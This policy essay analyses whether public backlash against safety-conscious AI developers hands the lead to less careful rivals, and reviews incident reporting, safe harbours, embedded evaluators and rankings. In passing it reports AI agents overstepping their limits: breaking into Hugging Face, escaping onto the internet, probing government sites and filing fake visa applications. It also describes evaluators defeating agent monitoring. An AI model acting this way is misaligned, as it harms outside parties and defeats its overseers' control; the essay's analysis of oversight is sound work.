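| Developer | Safety grade | Best model | Score | Points behind | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | None |
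| OpenAI | C | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 months |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 months |
| Meta | D+ | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 months |
| Thinking Machines | No grade | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 10.6 months |
| Mistral | F | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17 months |

Anthropic and OpenAI had almost the same score. The gap was much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, and even a 2-point gap would amount to a lead of less than two months. If one of them stops for two months, the other is the company most likely to overtake it, and it has almost the same safety grade.

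Google is probably closer to the lead than it looks here, because its best model on the list comes from its smaller, cheaper Flash line, and it released bigger models in the autumn. At these distances, xAI could take the lead through a pause only if Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped for more than five months, Google stopped too, and xAI kept going at full speed.

xAI has also been losing ground. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it was only 0.6 points behind the best model in the world. By August 2026 it was 6.3 points behind, despite a year in which its better-graded rivals faced a lot of public hostility. Meta did catch up, from 11.6 points behind in April 2025 to 6.0 a year later, but it slipped back to 7.3 by August. These trends don't tell us what would have happened without any backlash. Still, if backlash had been handing the lead to careless developers, xAI's decline would be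 surprising.

Open-weight models are another way to catch up, because anyone who downloads one can build on its maker's progress. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, up from its earlier estimate of three months and 7 points. The conversion between points and months is rough. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months, not four. The lag in hacking ability is longer than the general lag, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

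Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but American startups can build on them. Slowing the leading American developers could therefore help careless American companies that never train a large model.

A developer can also lose customers without losing the technical lead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual revenue. Customers who need only those tasks could switch even if no one has overtaken Anthropic.

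### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several delays during the year. Some stopped training, while others only kept a finished model from the public.

| Company and date | Length | What stopped | What rivals released around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February–June | About four months | General release of Mythos | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Meta's Muse Spark; xAI's Grok 4.20 |
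| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned training run | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5; Meta's Muse Spark 1.2; xAI's Grok 4.6; Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Muse Spark 1.2; Grok 4.6; Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
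| OpenAI, October | Release shelved; next Astra came on 17 November | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2; Google's Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Anthropic, November–January | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra; Google's Gemini 4 Neon |

Anthropic's longest delay, of Mythos, came before most of the year's incidents. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In those months the lead passed to OpenAI, which had the second-best safety grade and set three new top scores on Epoch's index. Anthropic took first place back with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. xAI fell further behind, from about 4 points below the leader in February to almost 9 in July.

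Anthropic could hold back Mythos's release without stopping research, since it could keep using and improving the model internally. Holding it back also gave competitors nothing new to copy. Anthropic's losses were mostly in sales and prestige, which is probably why it recovered so fast.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Profile reported that smaller training runs and tests had continued throughout.

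Meta then briefly moved ahead of OpenAI by one measure. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, five fewer than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and also fewer than Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3, according to scores quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed its index and had Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place. Meta's lead may therefore have reflected the choice of tests more than anything OpenAI lost in its pause. Although it lasted less than a week, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a less careful developer passing a more careful one.

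Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Meta, xAI and Google released better models in August, but Anthropic still came first when Artificial Analysis tested Astra in September.

In September, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet through a configuration error. This was its second halt in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

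OpenAI used its 11-day pause in training to have its own agents try to escape. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That seems a good result for 11 days. But the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring earlier in the year, and they hadn't verified the company's fixes.

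OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, not counting the longer hold on its largest run. Even if OpenAI had done nothing else in that time and its competitors had worked at full speed, they would have gained only about 1 point on it on Epoch's index. xAI was more than 5 points behind in August.

OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a replacement, which launched on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra.

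OpenAI lost some ground during that wait. Fable 5.2 beat the old Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on Artificial Analysis' overall index at a lower price. In the version of the index Mynavi News reported in November, the old Astra scored about 57, Carbon 60 and Fable 5.2 65. The new Astra scored 62, which put OpenAI back ahead of Google but not Anthropic. Anthropic and Google, the companies that benefited, were the two other developers with the best safety grades.

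**Anthropic's delayed training run.** On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. Anthropic delayed it to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

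UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments are continuing during the delay and will make up for part of the lost time. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Those moves could slow the company for much longer than six weeks.

Google does not appear to be waiting. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last of them, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Nobody will know who gained from Anthropic's delay until the date when the postponed model was originally due.

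Anthropic may not have given up much. Tech Trenches complains that no outsider saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The writer still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of "more than a month" in its October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in that filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

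Not all of these delays are evidence that backlash slows careful developers. OpenAI's two training pauses followed security failures that would have justified stopping even if the public had never heard of them. Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay. Criticism may have encouraged both companies to act, but they also had their own reasons.

### Did less careful developers gain customers or staff?

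Meta made the main gain in rank, moving ahead of OpenAI for a few days. xAI and Mistral made no comparable gain. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first models in July, and they were about nine months behind the leaders.

Customers are harder to track, because companies rarely publish usage figures that would show a change over a two-week pause. Most businesses would have noticed little anyway, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models while it paused training, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, when its next pretraining run was already late.

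Investors don't seem to have been deterred either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News, even though its filing had disclosed the delay. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei's essay appeared, though Tech Trenches points out that some funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

Investors may still limit how careful a company can be. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* contrasts Anthropic's 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer, and attributes the difference to pressure to keep up. This is plausible, because if only one company waited 90 days after each new model, it could lose most of a typical lead. Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment, though, so Anthropic might lengthen it.

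Caution may help a company keep and attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that rival employers became much more interested in the practice once a few candidates gave this as their reason. He has an interest in believing this, but it gives a reason to doubt that a pause would send researchers, especially those who care about safety, to xAI. Researchers who mainly want to build the most capable model might still leave, and they are the ones a careless competitor would most like to hire.

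All of this evidence comes from short delays at one or two companies, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if lawsuits and regulators stopped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a year. xAI and Meta would then have time to catch up even if s were only about 0.6, unless the same rules stopped them too.

Pausing could also set a developer back further if AI speeds up research. UNN reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If better models help developers build still better ones faster, a developer that pauses loses both the months of the pause and some of the speed it would have had afterwards. A lead that now takes five months to close might then disappear in much less time. The effect could also work against followers, since the leading company has the best AI to help with its research.

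### What a startup would need to catch up

Catching up takes far less computing when the aim is to match last year's abilities rather than this year's. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released six months after Grok 4, has a similar score to Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates that Kimi took about 1/86 as many operations to train, though its figure for Grok 4 is speculative.

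The costs below use the same chip speed and rental price as the earlier estimate for 10^26 operations. They also assume that training lasts 90 days and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling.

| | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Grok 4 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 148.2 | 147.4 |
| Training operations | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Rent for chips | $8 million | $700 million |
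| Chips needed | 1,900 | 160,000 |
| Power | 2.6 megawatts | 225 megawatts |

Many startups could afford the $8 million, but it would have bought them a model about 7 points, or roughly six months, behind the frontier of January 2026. These figures also leave out failed experiments, salaries, and the cost of running the model for customers. Moonshot could spend so much less partly because it came later and could learn from others, so its spending doesn't show how much a developer would need to spend to get there first.

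To train a model at the scale of Grok 4, a company needs a site with 225 megawatts of power as well as money. xAI went ahead in Memphis despite local opposition, but few startups have an owner with Musk's money and willingness to fight. The $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November would pay for more than 100 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Hiring is also expensive. In 2025 Meta recruited more than 50 AI specialists, sometimes with offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Quartz's *Meta said to be pausing its very expensive AI hiring spree*. Meta started with a disappointing model and could already afford as many chips as almost anyone, but a year later it had only halved its distance from the frontier.

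If a careful developer paused for a few months, an obscure startup would therefore be unlikely to take the lead. Meta and xAI would be much more likely to, since they already have the chips, power and money. An exception would be a startup that discovered a much cheaper way to train models. It could overtake the leaders without a pause, although a pause would help.

### What happened with police facial recognition

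The closest precedent for careful companies stepping back from an AI market is facial recognition for police. IBM left the general facial recognition business on 8 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its Rekognition software, which it later extended indefinitely. On 11 June, Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Researchers and civil rights groups had criticised the companies for years, partly because tests had found more errors with darker-skinned faces.

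Clearview AI, a New York startup, kept selling face recognition to police. It had copied billions of photos from social networks and other websites without permission, so that police could upload a picture of a stranger and often identify them. In January 2021 the company claimed that more than 2,400 police agencies used it. Two years later its chief executive told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for American police.

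The evidence that the withdrawals caused Clearview's success is weak, even though the case looks like what the backlash argument predicts, with famous companies giving in to public pressure while a little-known and less scrupulous one kept the customers. Clearview was already spreading quickly while Amazon was still in the market. In January 2020, five months before anyone withdrew, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that, by Clearview's count, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the past year. BuzzFeed News later obtained data showing that staff at 1,803 public bodies had used or tried it by February 2020. These counts aren't fully comparable with Clearview's claim of 2,400, because many of the early users were only on free trials.

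The three companies also had few police customers to lose. When Microsoft made its promise, it said it wasn't selling facial recognition to American police departments. Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon, which used Rekognition to search about 300,000 of its own jail photos. Clearview, by contrast, could identify people the police had never photographed. Rekognition wouldn't have satisfied an officer who wanted that, and a department that only wanted to search its own photos could go to established suppliers such as NEC and Idemia.

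Amazon might have become a bigger competitor if it had stayed, so its withdrawal could still have helped Clearview in later years. The boycott of police work seems to have kept three companies out of a business where they had little presence, and to have done very little to stop the technology. The restrictions on Clearview came from courts and regulators. Several European authorities fined it, and under a 2022 legal settlement it agreed not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States.

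Clearview could do all this because entering the market was cheap. It had raised only about $7 million by early 2020, roughly one-hundredth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The methods for matching faces were in published papers, and the photos were on the open internet. A startup could not replace Anthropic or OpenAI at the frontier with a similar amount of money.

The comparison with IBM works better for products that don't need the best model. If the leading developers stopped offering chatbots for teenagers, or refused to help with some kind of surveillance, a small company could build the same product on an open-weight model a few months behind theirs. For uses like these, a careful developer's refusal may have as little effect as IBM's did.

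## Can pressure be directed at the least careful developers?

Critics of AI companies have limited time and disagree about how much of it to spend on the developers with the best safety records. Some would mostly leave those developers alone. If criticism slows Anthropic but not xAI, then criticising Anthropic helps xAI, even when the criticism is fair.

### Should critics spare the careful firms?

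Grace replied that most AI researchers don't want to cause a disaster and many agree that AI might cause one, so asking them to slow down is cooperating with them rather than betraying them. She also doubted that it matters much who builds the most powerful AI first, because if nobody knows how to control it, a careful developer would cause the same catastrophe as a careless one.

Her third reply is that racing may not be in anyone's interest. She describes a game in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. If there is no disaster and only one player built, that player takes 10 units from the other. You do best by making the same choice as your rival. If your rival builds, you lose an average of 6 units by building and 10 by holding back.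 If your rival holds back, you lose an average of 1 unit by building and nothing by holding back.

Whether a player should build depends heavily on the risk. With the same payoffs, a player who puts the chance of disaster below 45% should build regardless of what the rival does, and one who puts it above 90% should never build. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, which seems to favour racing with those payoffs. But she made the payoffs up, and losing everything is surely worse than ten times the cost of building. If disaster means a loss of 100 units, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%.

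In a more detailed model, she assumes that half of one player's safety work also benefits its rival. Under the numbers she chose, a player should work only on safety, even though this leaves it no chance of building advanced AI first. She warns that her models probably aren't very good. This result also depends on the rival using the other player's safety research. A company with two or three people on its safety team, as xAI reportedly had for Grok, might not do that.

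Other people who worry about AI think critics have been too gentle with the leading companies. Many critics know employees of these companies and treat thoughtful essays and candid incident reports as signs of good faith. But a company that wanted to win the race and keep the public calm might publish the same things. On this view, critics should ease off only when a company acts against its own interests, such as by supporting a law that hurts its business or giving up any right to approve what outside evaluators publish. People who hold this view can still accept that OpenAI and Anthropic reveal more than most of their rivals, and that pressure aimed mainly at the most open companies could make them less open. The remedy would be to press the secretive companies harder as well.

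A third group welcomes hostility to AI in general. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that an unpopular industry faces resistance everywhere: whistleblowers expect more support, companies make promises that activists can hold them to, and local councils and state attorneys general can win votes by obstructing AI companies. Grace similarly argues that people don't need to understand a technology to slow it down. The essay concedes that hostility could backfire by encouraging companies to fake concern about safety or work in secret.

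General hostility may also affect some developers more than others. Google gave up its Indianapolis data centre while xAI kept building in Memphis. If working on AI became shameful, the researchers most likely to quit would be those who care what the public thinks, and Anthropic probably employs more of them than xAI does.

The three groups make different assumptions about how developers respond to pressure. People who would spare careful developers must assume that criticism slows those developers down but doesn't change what careless ones do. Opponents of leniency must assume that careful developers respond by becoming safer or more open, not more secretive. People who welcome general hostility must assume that it can affect even companies whose owners enjoy a fight, through laws, investors or recruits if shame doesn't work.

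The second of the three assumptions fits 2026 best, though not perfectly. Under pressure, OpenAI disclosed more incidents and let assessors in, but limited whom they could talk to. Its pauses were too short for xAI to take the lead. Meta and xAI changed their products when the public could see the harm, but there is little sign that they slowed their research.

Critics can't fully control which companies the public gets angry at, so whether critics spare or press careful companies may matter less than what they ask governments to do. Some measures would put more of the burden on developers that now benefit from staying silent.

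### Require every capable developer to report

If every developer has to report its incidents, reporting one no longer makes a company stand out. Existing laws are too narrow to have this effect. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, notes that California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. GovAI wants developers to also report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, and rules on what data developers must keep for investigators.

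The White House seemed to go further in October, when it demanded prompt incident reports. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said companies had a national security duty to notify the people affected and repair the harm, and expected them to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. A few days later, the group put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents, as Hoefer recounts.

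The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published ten voluntary practices for developers in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that breach the limits their operator set, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves because a hacker gave it instructions. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

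This definition is much broader than those in the state laws, which mostly require deaths, injuries or enormous damage. Anthropic's visa applications would probably qualify. The agencies ask developers to share control incidents and near misses with the federal government and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

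But a voluntary system could widen the gap between open and secretive companies. A careful developer might send the government a long list of near misses while a careless one sent nothing. The White House's demand has much the same weakness until it comes with inspections or penalties. It followed one company's voluntary reports and gave silent companies little new reason to disclose problems.

Congress could make reporting compulsory. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers independent evaluation and reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill based on a framework it published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if it had AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI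 research spending above $1 billion. The spending threshold improves on the state thresholds because it could cover a heavily funded startup that has no product yet. The draft bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which would suit a company that operates in every state. Congress had passed none of the competing bills by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

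Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported in November that an expert group convened by Governor Newsom had recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and broader incident reporting. Including every company would close the gap in coverage of small developers, but it would also bring back the problem of fixed costs, unless the standards for a ten-person startup were very light.

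The main weakness of any reporting duty is that a company can't report what it never noticed. Collecting reports from other people too would partly solve this. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries where accidents can be deadly and found that several gather reports from many sources. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the American aviation regulator. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. These collisions are easy to admit because they are rarely anyone's fault, so a reporting system for AI incidents would probably capture a smaller share.

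Testing contractors could also report incidents like the summer's break-ins. Irregular, one such contractor, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real companies. If the law had required contractors to report incidents, and Irregular had noticed the one involving Google's model, regulators would have learned of it despite Google's silence from May to September.

### Protect companies that report in good faith

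A safe harbour shields people from some penalties for what they report. The best-known example comes from American aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

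The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
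2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the person for more details.
3. NASA removes anything that identifies the person. It sends back the part of the form with their name on it, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
4. NASA adds the anonymous report to a public database, and alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards.
5. If the FAA learns about the mistake some other way, it can still rule that the pilot broke the rules. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can show that they reported an inadvertent violation within ten days.

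The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders, as TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* summarises. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

A typical report describes a small mistake that nobody would otherwise hear about. The pilot who wrote CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* once clipped the edge of the restricted airspace around a major airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so the pilot heard permission to enter when the controller had said to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could kill people on a busier day.

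In terms of the reporting formula, the system makes it less damaging to report a problem, but no less damaging to be exposed after staying silent. Several people have proposed doing the same for AI. Wei and Heim argue that a single system rarely succeeds at both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people stop volunteering information to an agency that can fine them for it. They suggest that governments might need two, for example a confidential one for companies and staff, and another where the public reports harm and regulators can follow up with audits. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

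An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a bond that developers would pay up front and get back gradually as long as they reported in good faith. Developers that withheld information would then lose money even if nobody exposed them, although somebody would still have to judge whether a developer that reported nothing was safe, had missed a risk, or was lying.

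The White House has also moved in this direction. At a meeting in November, its task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News. An unnamed official said existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. The chairman of the FTC, which had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic a month earlier, attended the meeting. This was a sharp change from October, when the task force warned companies of unspecified consequences if they didn't report.

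A safe harbour would probably work less well for AI developers than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing the name from a report is usually enough to hide who the pilot was. The Future of Life Institute's ranking includes only five US developers, and a detailed account of an incident could easily reveal which one was responsible. Newspapers also don't cover a private pilot's navigation error, whereas bad publicity is much of what an AI developer fears, and waiving a fine doesn't prevent it. Individual employees might benefit more than companies. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation workers, and an AI version could let engineers report problems that their managers would rather keep quiet.

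The exclusion of repeat offenders would also need rethinking. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find several incidents, so withdrawing protection after the first would penalize thorough searches.

A more serious objection is that the safe harbour could stop victims from suing. Suppose a developer skips a basic security check, its agents damage a hospital's computers, and it reports the damage within a day. If the hospital can't sue, it pays for the developer's negligence, and the developer has less reason to do the check next time. Aviation mostly avoids this problem because the waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties and excludes accidents, so anyone a pilot injures can still sue.

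An AI safe harbour with the same limits would protect near misses and harmless incidents, but not an attack like the one on Hugging Face. That seems reasonable, but companies could still be sued privately, so they would hesitate to report anything that had hurt someone. The White House's version is harder to judge because the reported recommendation didn't specify what it would exclude. It also applied only to federal agencies, so it wouldn't stop state attorneys general or victims from suing.

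### Send outsiders in

Reporting duties and safe harbours rely on the company to find its own problems, whereas independent auditors and embedded evaluators can look for them directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

They describe two early trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That one person found several in three weeks suggests that a larger team would find more. In the second trial, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access some of the relevant data. There was so much material that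 they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments of how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from these reports but not unflattering findings. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board and eventually to the government. These terms are much stricter than the ones OpenAI has accepted.

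Embedded assessments have drawbacks. Evaluators will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and employees have to spend time helping them. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, supervision, and a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a competitor.

The bigger problem is that evaluators have had access only to companies that volunteered. Both trials took place at the two developers with the best safety grades. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have expressed general support for the idea, but that is much easier than giving outsiders access to internal systems. If evaluators publish several faults at Anthropic every few months and nobody examines xAI, a casual reader could conclude that Anthropic is the more dangerous company. Voluntary assessments could therefore increase the pressure on the developers that accept them.

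Compulsory audits would apply to careless developers as well as careful ones. Illinois's annual audits will cover every large frontier developer from 2028. Amodei's November outline for federal legislation would require embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar thinks regulation of this kind is too weak and has proposed banning AI that humans can't control. Such a ban would also bind careless developers if the government could enforce it.

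Even with a law, there may not be enough good evaluators. METR is already working at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would need many more people to cover Google, Meta and xAI too. If those companies could choose and pay their own auditors, the most careless would have the strongest reason to hire a lenient one. A new California law begins to address this by creating a registry of AI auditors and setting standards for their independence.

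### Name the laggards

A public ranking needs no new law and, if outsiders can test the products, no cooperation from the companies. It shows journalists, customers and campaigners which companies to pressure. The best evidence that this can work is several years old and concerns a much simpler kind of AI.

In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a study of software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They tested it on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the researchers named all three companies.

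Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test, adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The table shows how often each product misclassified darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
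| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had improved a great deal, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, were doing worse than any of them. This fits the idea that companies fix what critics embarrass them about. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they might also have been improving, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used and could have tuned their software to those photographs.

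The lesson may not transfer easily to frontier AI. Misclassifying faces is a narrow fault, which outsiders can measure with a set of photographs and companies can fix with better training data. A safety grade covers dozens of practices, many of them hidden, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more documents.

xAI in 2025 is the closest recent case of a badly graded developer changing after critics named it. In February it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. It missed the deadline, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly pointed this out. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it for this, and the Future of Life Institute gave the company a D. On 20 August xAI published a final framework and a report on Grok 4.

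Criticism may have helped prompt xAI's safety documents, but EU regulation may have too. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which calls for a framework. The documents didn't make xAI's products safe. Four months later, Grok was editing photographs to undress people, and by July 2026 xAI's grade had fallen to an F. Meta rose in the ranking over the same winter and spring, but there is no evidence that its earlier grade was the reason.

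Rankings can still offset some of the disclosure penalty if they reward companies for reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) does this by examining how developers handle incidents and whom they tell. A ranking that only counted known incidents would instead put the companies that look hardest for them at the bottom.

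### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can withdraw it or block a dangerous use, but once the company has released the weights, anyone with a copy can keep running the model. California's expert group wants the state to be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, but such an order would do little about copies on private computers around the world.

In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer might know no more about it than anyone else. Matias and Zhang therefore want a reporting system that doesn't depend on developers.

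Some of the remedies still reach companies that release open weights, but most work better before the release than after it:

| Remedy | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Can reveal dangerous test results, if the developer runs the tests | Depend mainly on victims, researchers and companies that host the model |
| Safe harbours | Can encourage a developer to admit that a model is dangerous | Of little use when the developer doesn't know about the incident |
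| Embedded assessments | Can find a danger while the developer can still keep the weights private | Can only improve the next model |
| Public rankings | Have little to test | Can use thorough tests that need no permission |

Rankings have an advantage with open models, because outsiders can examine them more closely than closed ones. They can also remove a model's safeguards, as a criminal might, to see what it does without them. But if these tests reveal a problem, the developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. A hosting company such as Hugging Face could remove the official version, which would slow down casual users but not determined ones.

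The other remedies are harder to apply to foreign developers. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and an American state can't easily send auditors to DeepSeek or Alibaba. It could still regulate American companies that offer those models to customers, including startups that build products on them. Meta is easier to regulate when it releases open weights, because it is American, rich and already subject to the state laws. But an outside assessor would have to evaluate each model before its weights go public, and none of the state laws requires that.
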